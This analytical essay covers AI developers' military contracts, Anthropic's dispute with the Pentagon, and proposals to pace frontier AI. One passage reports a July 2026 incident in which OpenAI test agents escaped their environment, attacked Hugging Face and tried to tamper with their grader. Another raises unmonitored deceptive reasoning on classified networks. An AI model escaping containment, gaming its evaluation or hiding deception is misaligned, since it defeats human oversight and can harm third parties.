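The Pentagon spread its early AI spending over several suppliers. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Pentagon had chosen Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. The phrase would leave the law as the only limit on what the military could do with a model.

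Google accepted such terms for classified networks in April. *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, relies on The Information, a technology news site that spoke to one person familiar with the deal. The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Work on classified networks includes mission planning and weapons targeting. Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, but Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

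Google did not dispute the agreement. Deccan Herald's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon*, an earlier version of the Reuters story, reports that a spokesperson for Google's government business unit called it an amendment to an existing contract. The article adds that Reuters could not verify The Information's report. Google told Reuters that it still believed nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It described access to its commercial models on standard industry terms as a responsible way to support national security. On 1 May the Pentagon itself named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The deal's existence is therefore well established, but the account of its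 exact wording still depends on The Information's source.

If that wording is accurate, the limits are weak. "Should not" expresses an expectation, and Google cannot enforce it without a veto. The Pentagon would decide what counts as appropriate human oversight. It has said it has no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement. The missing veto is less worrying if that statement can be trusted and future officials will abide by it.

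### Alex Turner's resignation

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about two months trying to prevent the deal and left the company after Google signed it. He gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and persuaded Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. The New York Times reported in March that some officials had become reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven and the brief made them fear it might withdraw again. The employees' objections seem to have made Google less attractive to the Pentagon for a few weeks.

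Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contracts that Google could accept. Under it, the military could not use Google's AI to select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, or to turn bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. It could still use the AI for missile defence, logistics and much intelligence analysis. A review body of seven senior employees would advise on contracts, and managers who overruled it would have to disclose this to AI staff in a yearly report.

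Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy employees evaluate it, but by Turner's account they had not done so when Google signed the agreement. The agreement contained no binding limit, and Turner concluded that Hassabis's place among Google's decision makers had made no difference in the case that tested it most clearly.

Outsiders can check only part of Turner's account. He does not quote private conversations without permission, and he acknowledges that readers cannot verify his descriptions of them. The contract terms are consistent with his claim that the objectors won nothing enforceable, but they do not show whether Hassabis or Dean argued against the deal in private and lost, or whether the first draft was worse.

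Google has also turned down weapons work more recently than Turner's conclusion might suggest. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Bloomberg reported that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, although Google's official reason was a lack of resources. Turner answers that the reviewers could object to the drones because they knew what the project was for. A contract that lets the military use a model for any lawful purpose does not list specific projects, and the military has no duty to tell Google when it uses the model to plan an air strike.

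He also raised a safety problem. Turner thinks any credible case for the safety of Google's models would depend on looking for signs of deception in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Google's engineers could not read that reasoning on classified networks, which are cut off from Google's own. The Pentagon could train its own staff to do it, but Turner doubts that it will by default. If he is right, a model with goals of its own would be supervised least on classified networks, where it could do the most damage.

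Few people followed Turner in leaving. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that a Google director was leaving over the military contracts. EconoTimes described the departures of two DeepMind researchers in October and cited a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to leave. More than 600 employees had signed a letter in April asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work, but staff pressure did not stop this contract. In 2018, protests by several thousand employees had been enough to end the Maven contract.

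### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic faced the same demand as Google and rejected it, although the Pentagon could turn to the same rivals. It was willing to serve the military. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special policy for government users, according to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That September the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

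These two limits matter only where they go further than the law. American surveillance laws predate modern AI, and Turner points out that they may allow an agency to use a model to analyse huge amounts of data about citizens. A promise to use Claude lawfully would therefore not give Anthropic what it wanted.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. In early March, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Officials had used the label mainly against firms linked to foreign adversaries. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

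Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on them. The first concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had used this law to punish Anthropic for its speech, and she permanently blocked that designation. The second covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one.

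Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant. Mondaq notes that the majority saw a risk in the way Anthropic trains Claude, even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wanted developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup. Under this ruling, the Pentagon might treat that kind of training as grounds for excluding a supplier.

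Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. At the end of November the court had not announced a decision, and the exclusion remained in force.

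Anthropic and the Pentagon still describe their disagreement differently. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as complaining that the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would cover a large part of what an army does, far more than the two bans in Anthropic's petition, which cover uses that the Pentagon says it does not want.

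### What the refusal cost and what it withheld

Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Even so, it completed one of the largest stock-market listings in history on 19 November, while the exclusion was in force. Unlike a specialist weapons maker, a developer with many private customers can survive losing a military one.

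The Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately. Freedom Bunker repeats a CNBC report that American forces used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. The 180 days in the removal order ran out on 2 September, and Mondaq gives 30 September as the deadline for ending all use. On 11 September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified work and had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use. In the formula, *q* turned out to be close to 1 after about seven months. The public does not know how much worse the substitutes are. The Pentagon kept using Claude while it prepared them, so it was never without a frontier model for long.

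The seven months also show that a supplier can be hard to replace even in a market with many rivals. A model must pass security checks and run on closed networks before soldiers can use it for classified work, and Claude had already done both. Michael said the Pentagon would "never again" depend on a single AI provider. The Pentagon responded to Anthropic much as one would expect a state to respond if its only supplier refused. It set a deadline, punished the refusal and made sure that no company would be in the same position again.

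### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's deadline and one day after Anthropic's refusal. The company had once banned all "military and warfare" uses of its models but removed that wording from its policy in January 2024. OpenAI claimed that the agreement protected the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic had wanted. Some analysts concluded that the contract language left wide loopholes.

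In May, Michael described the agreements with OpenAI, Google and six other companies as support for "all lawful use cases". His description and OpenAI's can both be true if the limits in OpenAI's contract forbid only what the law already forbids. In that case, OpenAI accepted the term that Anthropic rejected. If OpenAI's limits go further than the law, it is hard to see why the Pentagon would have agreed to them after punishing Anthropic for asking for such limits. Hegseth may have objected to Anthropic's public stance as well as to its terms, as Judge Lin found.

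OpenAI's agreement has remained in place, and OpenAI and the other suppliers got more of the work because Anthropic left. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses records that the news site The Intercept sued to obtain, and describes a close relationship between the military and all four companies chosen in 2025. Anthropic was one of the four, so the companies disagree about particular uses, not about whether to serve the military at all.

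The dispute may have affected norms somewhat. Google's contract and OpenAI's announcement both mention the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow, though Google's contract only states an expectation. But a company might have included the same words to satisfy worried employees without giving up much.

### Why DeepMind's condition ended

Direct revenue from the Pentagon does little to explain the decision. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in one year, this would have been about 0.06 per cent of the $350 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported for 2024. The indirect gains could be much larger, since Hassabis told Perrigo that government work helps Google in banking and health care. His statement is evidence of a commercial motive, but how much that motive influenced the decision is a guess.

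Hassabis also cited geopolitical danger, a believable reason given the war in Ukraine and the rivalry with China. But it explains selling to armies better than it explains giving up limits on how they use AI. Anthropic supplied the Pentagon's classified networks while keeping two limits, and Turner argues that Google could have defended democracies in the same way. Someone who expects an enemy to deploy autonomous weapons first could reply that a democracy needs those weapons most, though Hassabis has not made that argument in public.

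The condition could end because Google owned DeepMind. DeepMind relied on Google for computing power, and Google had rejected its request for a semi-independent board. A subsidiary has little means of enforcing a contract against its owner. From the public evidence, though, Google does not appear to have simply overruled Hassabis, since he co-wrote the announcement of February 2025 and defended it two months later. It is unknown whether he would have made the same choice at an independent company.

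Government pressure in 2026 is well documented. Hegseth's order applied to all AI contracts, and every supplier had seen what happened to Anthropic by the time Google signed. Google may have signed out of fear, but this is an inference, because Google has never said so and no threat against it has become public. The 2026 pressure also can't explain Google's new principles, which were announced in February 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google in 2023, speculated that the company had feared ill treatment by the Trump administration, which had taken office two weeks before the announcement. He said he had no inside information.

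The order of events is consistent with the loss of exclusivity having mattered. DeepMind obtained its condition when it had no close rival, and Google dropped its weapons pledge when many companies had similar models. Hassabis gave the availability of those models as one reason for the change, though he did so after the decision. But Google refused Maven in 2018 when rivals were ready to take over, and Anthropic refused in 2026 when its rivals were even closer. Rivals made refusal less effective, and they gave a developer that wanted to sell a respectable reason for doing so. The claim that Hassabis asked for the condition because he expected to be alone, and would have kept it if he had been, is inference.

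## Outside rules: what changes when a developer has rivals

A developer that expects to have no rivals at the frontier can take the time to be careful. It also has good reason to accept an outside check, since no other lab could expose its mistakes or offer people an alternative. But if its leaders believe they are the safest people to control the technology, they may see a regulator's orders as interference from someone who understands it less.

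A developer with rivals loses time to them when it is cautious. If it is three months ahead and stops for four months to fix a fault, it restarts a month behind. If a law makes every lab stop for the same four months, it keeps its lead. Such a developer should therefore want rules that bind everyone, and it may especially want rules that burden its competitors more than itself.

DeepMind has been in both positions. Its leaders first asked for a board to oversee their own company, and later asked governments to oversee the whole industry.

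### DeepMind's oversight board

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got it to agree to the ban on military use and to an independent board that would oversee the technology they hoped to build. DeepMind had no close competitor and wanted a check on its own work, as the reasoning about a lone developer predicts. The founders probably also wanted a check on Google, which now owned their research. A board with outsiders on it would restrain Google at least as much as it restrained them.

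The board met only once, at SpaceX in 2015. Musk attended, and he co-founded OpenAI later that year. People who know enough about AI to supervise a lab could often use what they learn to compete with it.

The founders then spent years negotiating for something stronger, under the code name Project Mario. They wanted a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Google's parent company, Alphabet, and three independents. If DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed, whichever persuaded two of the independents would win by five votes to four, so neither could get its way alone. By contrast, Musk's 2017 plan for OpenAI would have let him appoint four of the seven board members, a majority.

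Google called off the talks in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that May. Alphabet had little reason to agree. It owned DeepMind and paid for its research, and in 2019 it wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Under the plan, Alphabet would have kept paying while giving up majority control of what might become its most valuable technology. DeepMind had little to offer in exchange and could not easily threaten to leave.

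Competition may have made agreement even harder. OpenAI had released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and a company with a serious competitor has more to lose by giving up some control of its best AI lab. But the founders still wanted a check on DeepMind, and they kept asking for the board for more than five years after OpenAI's founding gave them a rival. They needed their owner's permission to create it.

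### From a company board to governments

Hassabis's best-known proposals for public oversight came after ChatGPT's release. In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, he told The Guardian that the world should start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. He also wanted an international centre for safety research, modelled on CERN. Eventually, he said, there might be an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Unlike a board at DeepMind, such inspectors could also oversee rivals such as OpenAI.

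The summit achieved roughly the first stage. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The host government commissioned a scientific report, and several labs agreed to let governments test new models. Nobody created an inspectorate, and the labs' promises were voluntary.

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body for the United States. A national body is easier to create than an international one, and the companies at the top of Epoch AI's index are all American. If the body had legal powers, it could stop them from undercutting one another on safety. It would have no authority over the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose models are only months behind.

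By then Google had a commercial reason to want its competitors under supervision. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported in August that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman, while Google struggled to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. But Hassabis had wanted outside supervision when DeepMind was ahead, so slowing down the leaders cannot be his only motive.

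### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers also make rules for themselves, and some of these now depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. The original 2023 version committed it, with narrow exceptions, to pause training if its safety measures had not kept up. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment, and it now ties any pause to having a "significant lead" over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while others carried on.

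He argues that if the careful labs alone stop, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their influence. The new policy resembles the fully informed version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which the leader is only as careful as its lead allows and disaster often follows. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. A company that is three months ahead on public tests but doesn't know what its rivals have in the laboratory could decide either way in good faith.

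OpenAI's clause concerns safeguards rather than pauses. When it published a new version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced that if a competitor released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI attached four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the competitor has done this.
- It must judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
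- It must admit publicly that it is making the change.
- Its safeguards must remain "more protective" than the competitor's.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards of 0.4. OpenAI could then lower its safeguards to any level above 0.4, provided it met the other conditions. The condition about overall risk is easier to meet when the rival is more careless, because a criminal who can already use the rival's model gains little from OpenAI's. OpenAI's 2018 Charter had promised to help a careful rival, whereas the 2025 clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to a careless one.

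The requirement to admit the change publicly helps because it gives regulators and customers a chance to object, but a legal minimum for every developer would do more. If no company could lawfully release a dangerous model with safeguards below 0.8, OpenAI would rarely have grounds to use the clause, and Anthropic would risk less by stopping.

### What Anthropic would do alone

Anthropic's February policy also separated the precautions the company would take on its own from those it recommended to the whole industry. Its chief executive later made the same distinction about the speed of research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

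In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he now thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of new AI, and because OpenAI lost control of its agents in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, says that about 1,200 agents escaped their closed test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and the agents also tried to tamper with the system grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar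 but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he never explains the basis for that forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards for the test.

Anthropic immediately committed to what Amodei called embedded evaluators, outside experts with access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. A company that hosts them gives up some secrecy and convenience, but they need not slow its research much, so Anthropic could accept them without falling behind its rivals.

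Slowing the research itself would be a greater sacrifice, and Amodei made it conditional on others' cooperation. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. He also wanted the United States to seek agreements with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement in the essay, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause.

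Amodei thought regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective method. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he explained that it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". One would expect a developer with close rivals to want this.

### How rivals and governments replied

The day before the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told OpenAI's staff he was open to slowing down but worried that competitors would not want to coordinate (Devor, *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*). Altman then publicly agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*), which was the one step Anthropic was taking unilaterally.

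Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases would protect the public from some misuse, but labs could still use their best models to build even better ones, which is the process that worries Amodei most. Hassabis also endorsed a variation of Amodei's proposal, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

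American law makes it risky for the companies to agree on a slowdown. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a deal to restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller firms have questioned whether it would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. A law ordering every lab to wait would avoid much of this problem, because the labs would not need an agreement.

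Governments were less welcoming than the rival labs. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. But by the end of September, the White House had set up an incident hotline with China and announced a voluntary accord in which leading American companies promised stronger internal controls and outside audits.

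Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. But thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. DeepMind had the same difficulty with its board in 2015. Evaluators who might later join a competitor are a commercial risk, but if a lab keeps them away from its training methods, they cannot check where a dangerous fault may begin.

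### A speed limit on self-improvement

In the second essay, Amodei asked for laws in place of promises. Frontier companies would have to assess a model's risks when they started training it, when they started using it internally, and when they released it. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or one whose safeguards had fallen behind its abilities. Every frontier company would also have to admit embedded evaluators.

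Amodei's most unusual proposal would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve the next generation, except in safety work. People could study the model during the wait. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

The effect is easy to estimate. Suppose the next generation takes 100 days of research with the old model, and the new model would make the research *g* times as fast. Without a wait, the work takes 100/*g* days. If the lab must use the old model for the first *w* days, it takes

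*w* + (100 − *w*)/*g*

| Speed of research with the new model, *g* | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 83 days | 86 days | 98 days |
| 2 times | 50 days | 57 days | 95 days |
| 10 times | 10 days | 23 days | 91 days |

A 90-day wait delays a lab by only about two weeks when the new model speeds up research modestly. When the model makes research ten times as fast, the wait delays the lab by 81 days, and the whole cycle still takes about three months. The rule therefore slows a lab most during the kind of runaway progress it is meant to prevent. It would be less effective if a lab could classify a large improvement as a small one, or describe ordinary research as safety work.

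The table also shows why a lab would hesitate to adopt the long wait alone. If a rival's new model made research ten times as fast and the rival did not wait, the rival could finish nine generations of ten days each before the waiting lab finished one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own and asking Congress to impose the longer one on everyone.

Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents these measures as experiments that Anthropic may change, and says no incident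 caused the delay.

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The index supports his view. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is worth about 1.6 points, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led Google's best model by 3.6. If the delay carries through to the next release, Anthropic could lose nearly half of that lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Hassabis had supported pacing in September, but supporting a slowdown for everyone did not oblige Google to slow down alone.

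Some critics want much more, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and thinks careful developers can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer thought careful developers could do so, but, as thezvi points out, he does not explain how the company would find out that it was wrong.

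### Rules that suit the leaders

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the usual outcome, because companies want regulation that keeps competitors out. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing capture through "fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed in the dangers they described.

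A rule can protect the public and enrich its sponsor at once, so their sincerity does not settle the question. Il Foglio borrows an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed that Baptist preachers and illegal whisky sellers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the preachers because they wanted sobriety and the bootleggers because they wanted the customers. The newspaper argues that Amodei is both preacher and bootlegger, because Anthropic accepts a burden voluntarily and then gains if the state imposes it on companies that would have avoided it.

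The American Conservative predicts that such rules will crush new companies, which cannot pay for lawyers and auditors as easily as Anthropic can. The regulatory framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 partly addresses this concern, since it would exempt a start-up with twenty employees. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

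The thresholds do less for a medium-sized challenger. A fixed compliance cost always takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. For illustration, a cost of $50 million a year would take 10 per cent of revenue from a company earning $500 million, but 0.1 per cent from one earning $50 billion. An antitrust waiver would carry a different danger, because companies meeting to discuss safety could also discuss prices or agree to delay a product that threatened them all.

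Other parts of Amodei's proposal are hard to explain as an attempt at capture. A company that wanted federal law to protect it would normally ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield firms that followed the federal rules from lawsuits. In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei instead wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Anthropic's waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier. If Congress copied that condition, the waiting period would delay the leader more often than the companies trying to catch up.

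His proposals on China do fit the charge better. He wants tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, which would hurt the Chinese developers whose cheap open-weight models compete with Claude. He also fears what an authoritarian state could do with powerful AI. This stated security motive and his commercial interest both support the same policy, so his support for it is weak evidence about which matters more to him.

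A rule that Anthropic wrote for honest reasons could still be a bad one. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei spent pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who could switch it off. He has a point, because a regulator that can block any frontier model holds some of the power that critics of a single AI project fear. Letting courts review the regulator's decisions and requiring it to publish its reasons for each one would reduce the danger. It also matters who pays the evaluators. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that relies on a lab for so much income may hesitate to offend it, which is a reason for a public body to choose the evaluators and for all the labs to share the cost.

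### Labs with the same rivals have disagreed

Having rivals is not enough to make a developer support binding rules. Companies in the same race took different positions on SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it, and Anthropic concluded, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

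OpenAI has also changed its position on regulation without losing any rivals. In May 2023, Altman suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. By 2025, DeepSeek and others had made the race closer, yet his support for strict regulation had weakened, and he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. In September 2026, following the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules.

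One possible reason is that American law cannot bind a Chinese company. A federal rule protects a developer that worries mainly about other American labs, but one that worries mainly about DeepSeek may think the rule restricts it and not its rival. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a law slowed American labs by three months and didn't slow Chinese developers, a lead of 6 to 12 months would shrink to 3 to 9 months.

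Amodei would protect the lead by restricting China's access to chips. The New Indian Express doubts that this would work, citing a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and losing access to chips doesn't make it more afraid. On this view, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing might do more for a slowdown than export controls. Both governments would still need a way to check compliance, which is difficult because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much like one where it is answering users' questions.

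Beliefs about danger also seem to matter more than the number of competitors. Anthropic had strong rivals from its founding, but for years it mainly asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. In June 2025, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, Amodei argued that companies might stop disclosing this information voluntarily as their models grew more powerful. A year later he wanted binding tests and a government agency that could block a model. The Decoder attributes the change largely to Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview, which convinced him that the risks were clear enough to regulate.

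Rivalry can encourage restraint even when no law requires it. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete to seem responsible. He asks Anthropic's new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that a leading lab can exert more of this pressure but also speeds up the whole field. Thezvi thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even the industry's best safety practices woefully inadequate. Recruits can favor companies that take precautions they have heard of, but they cannot easily judge whether those precautions would work on a system more capable than any that exists.
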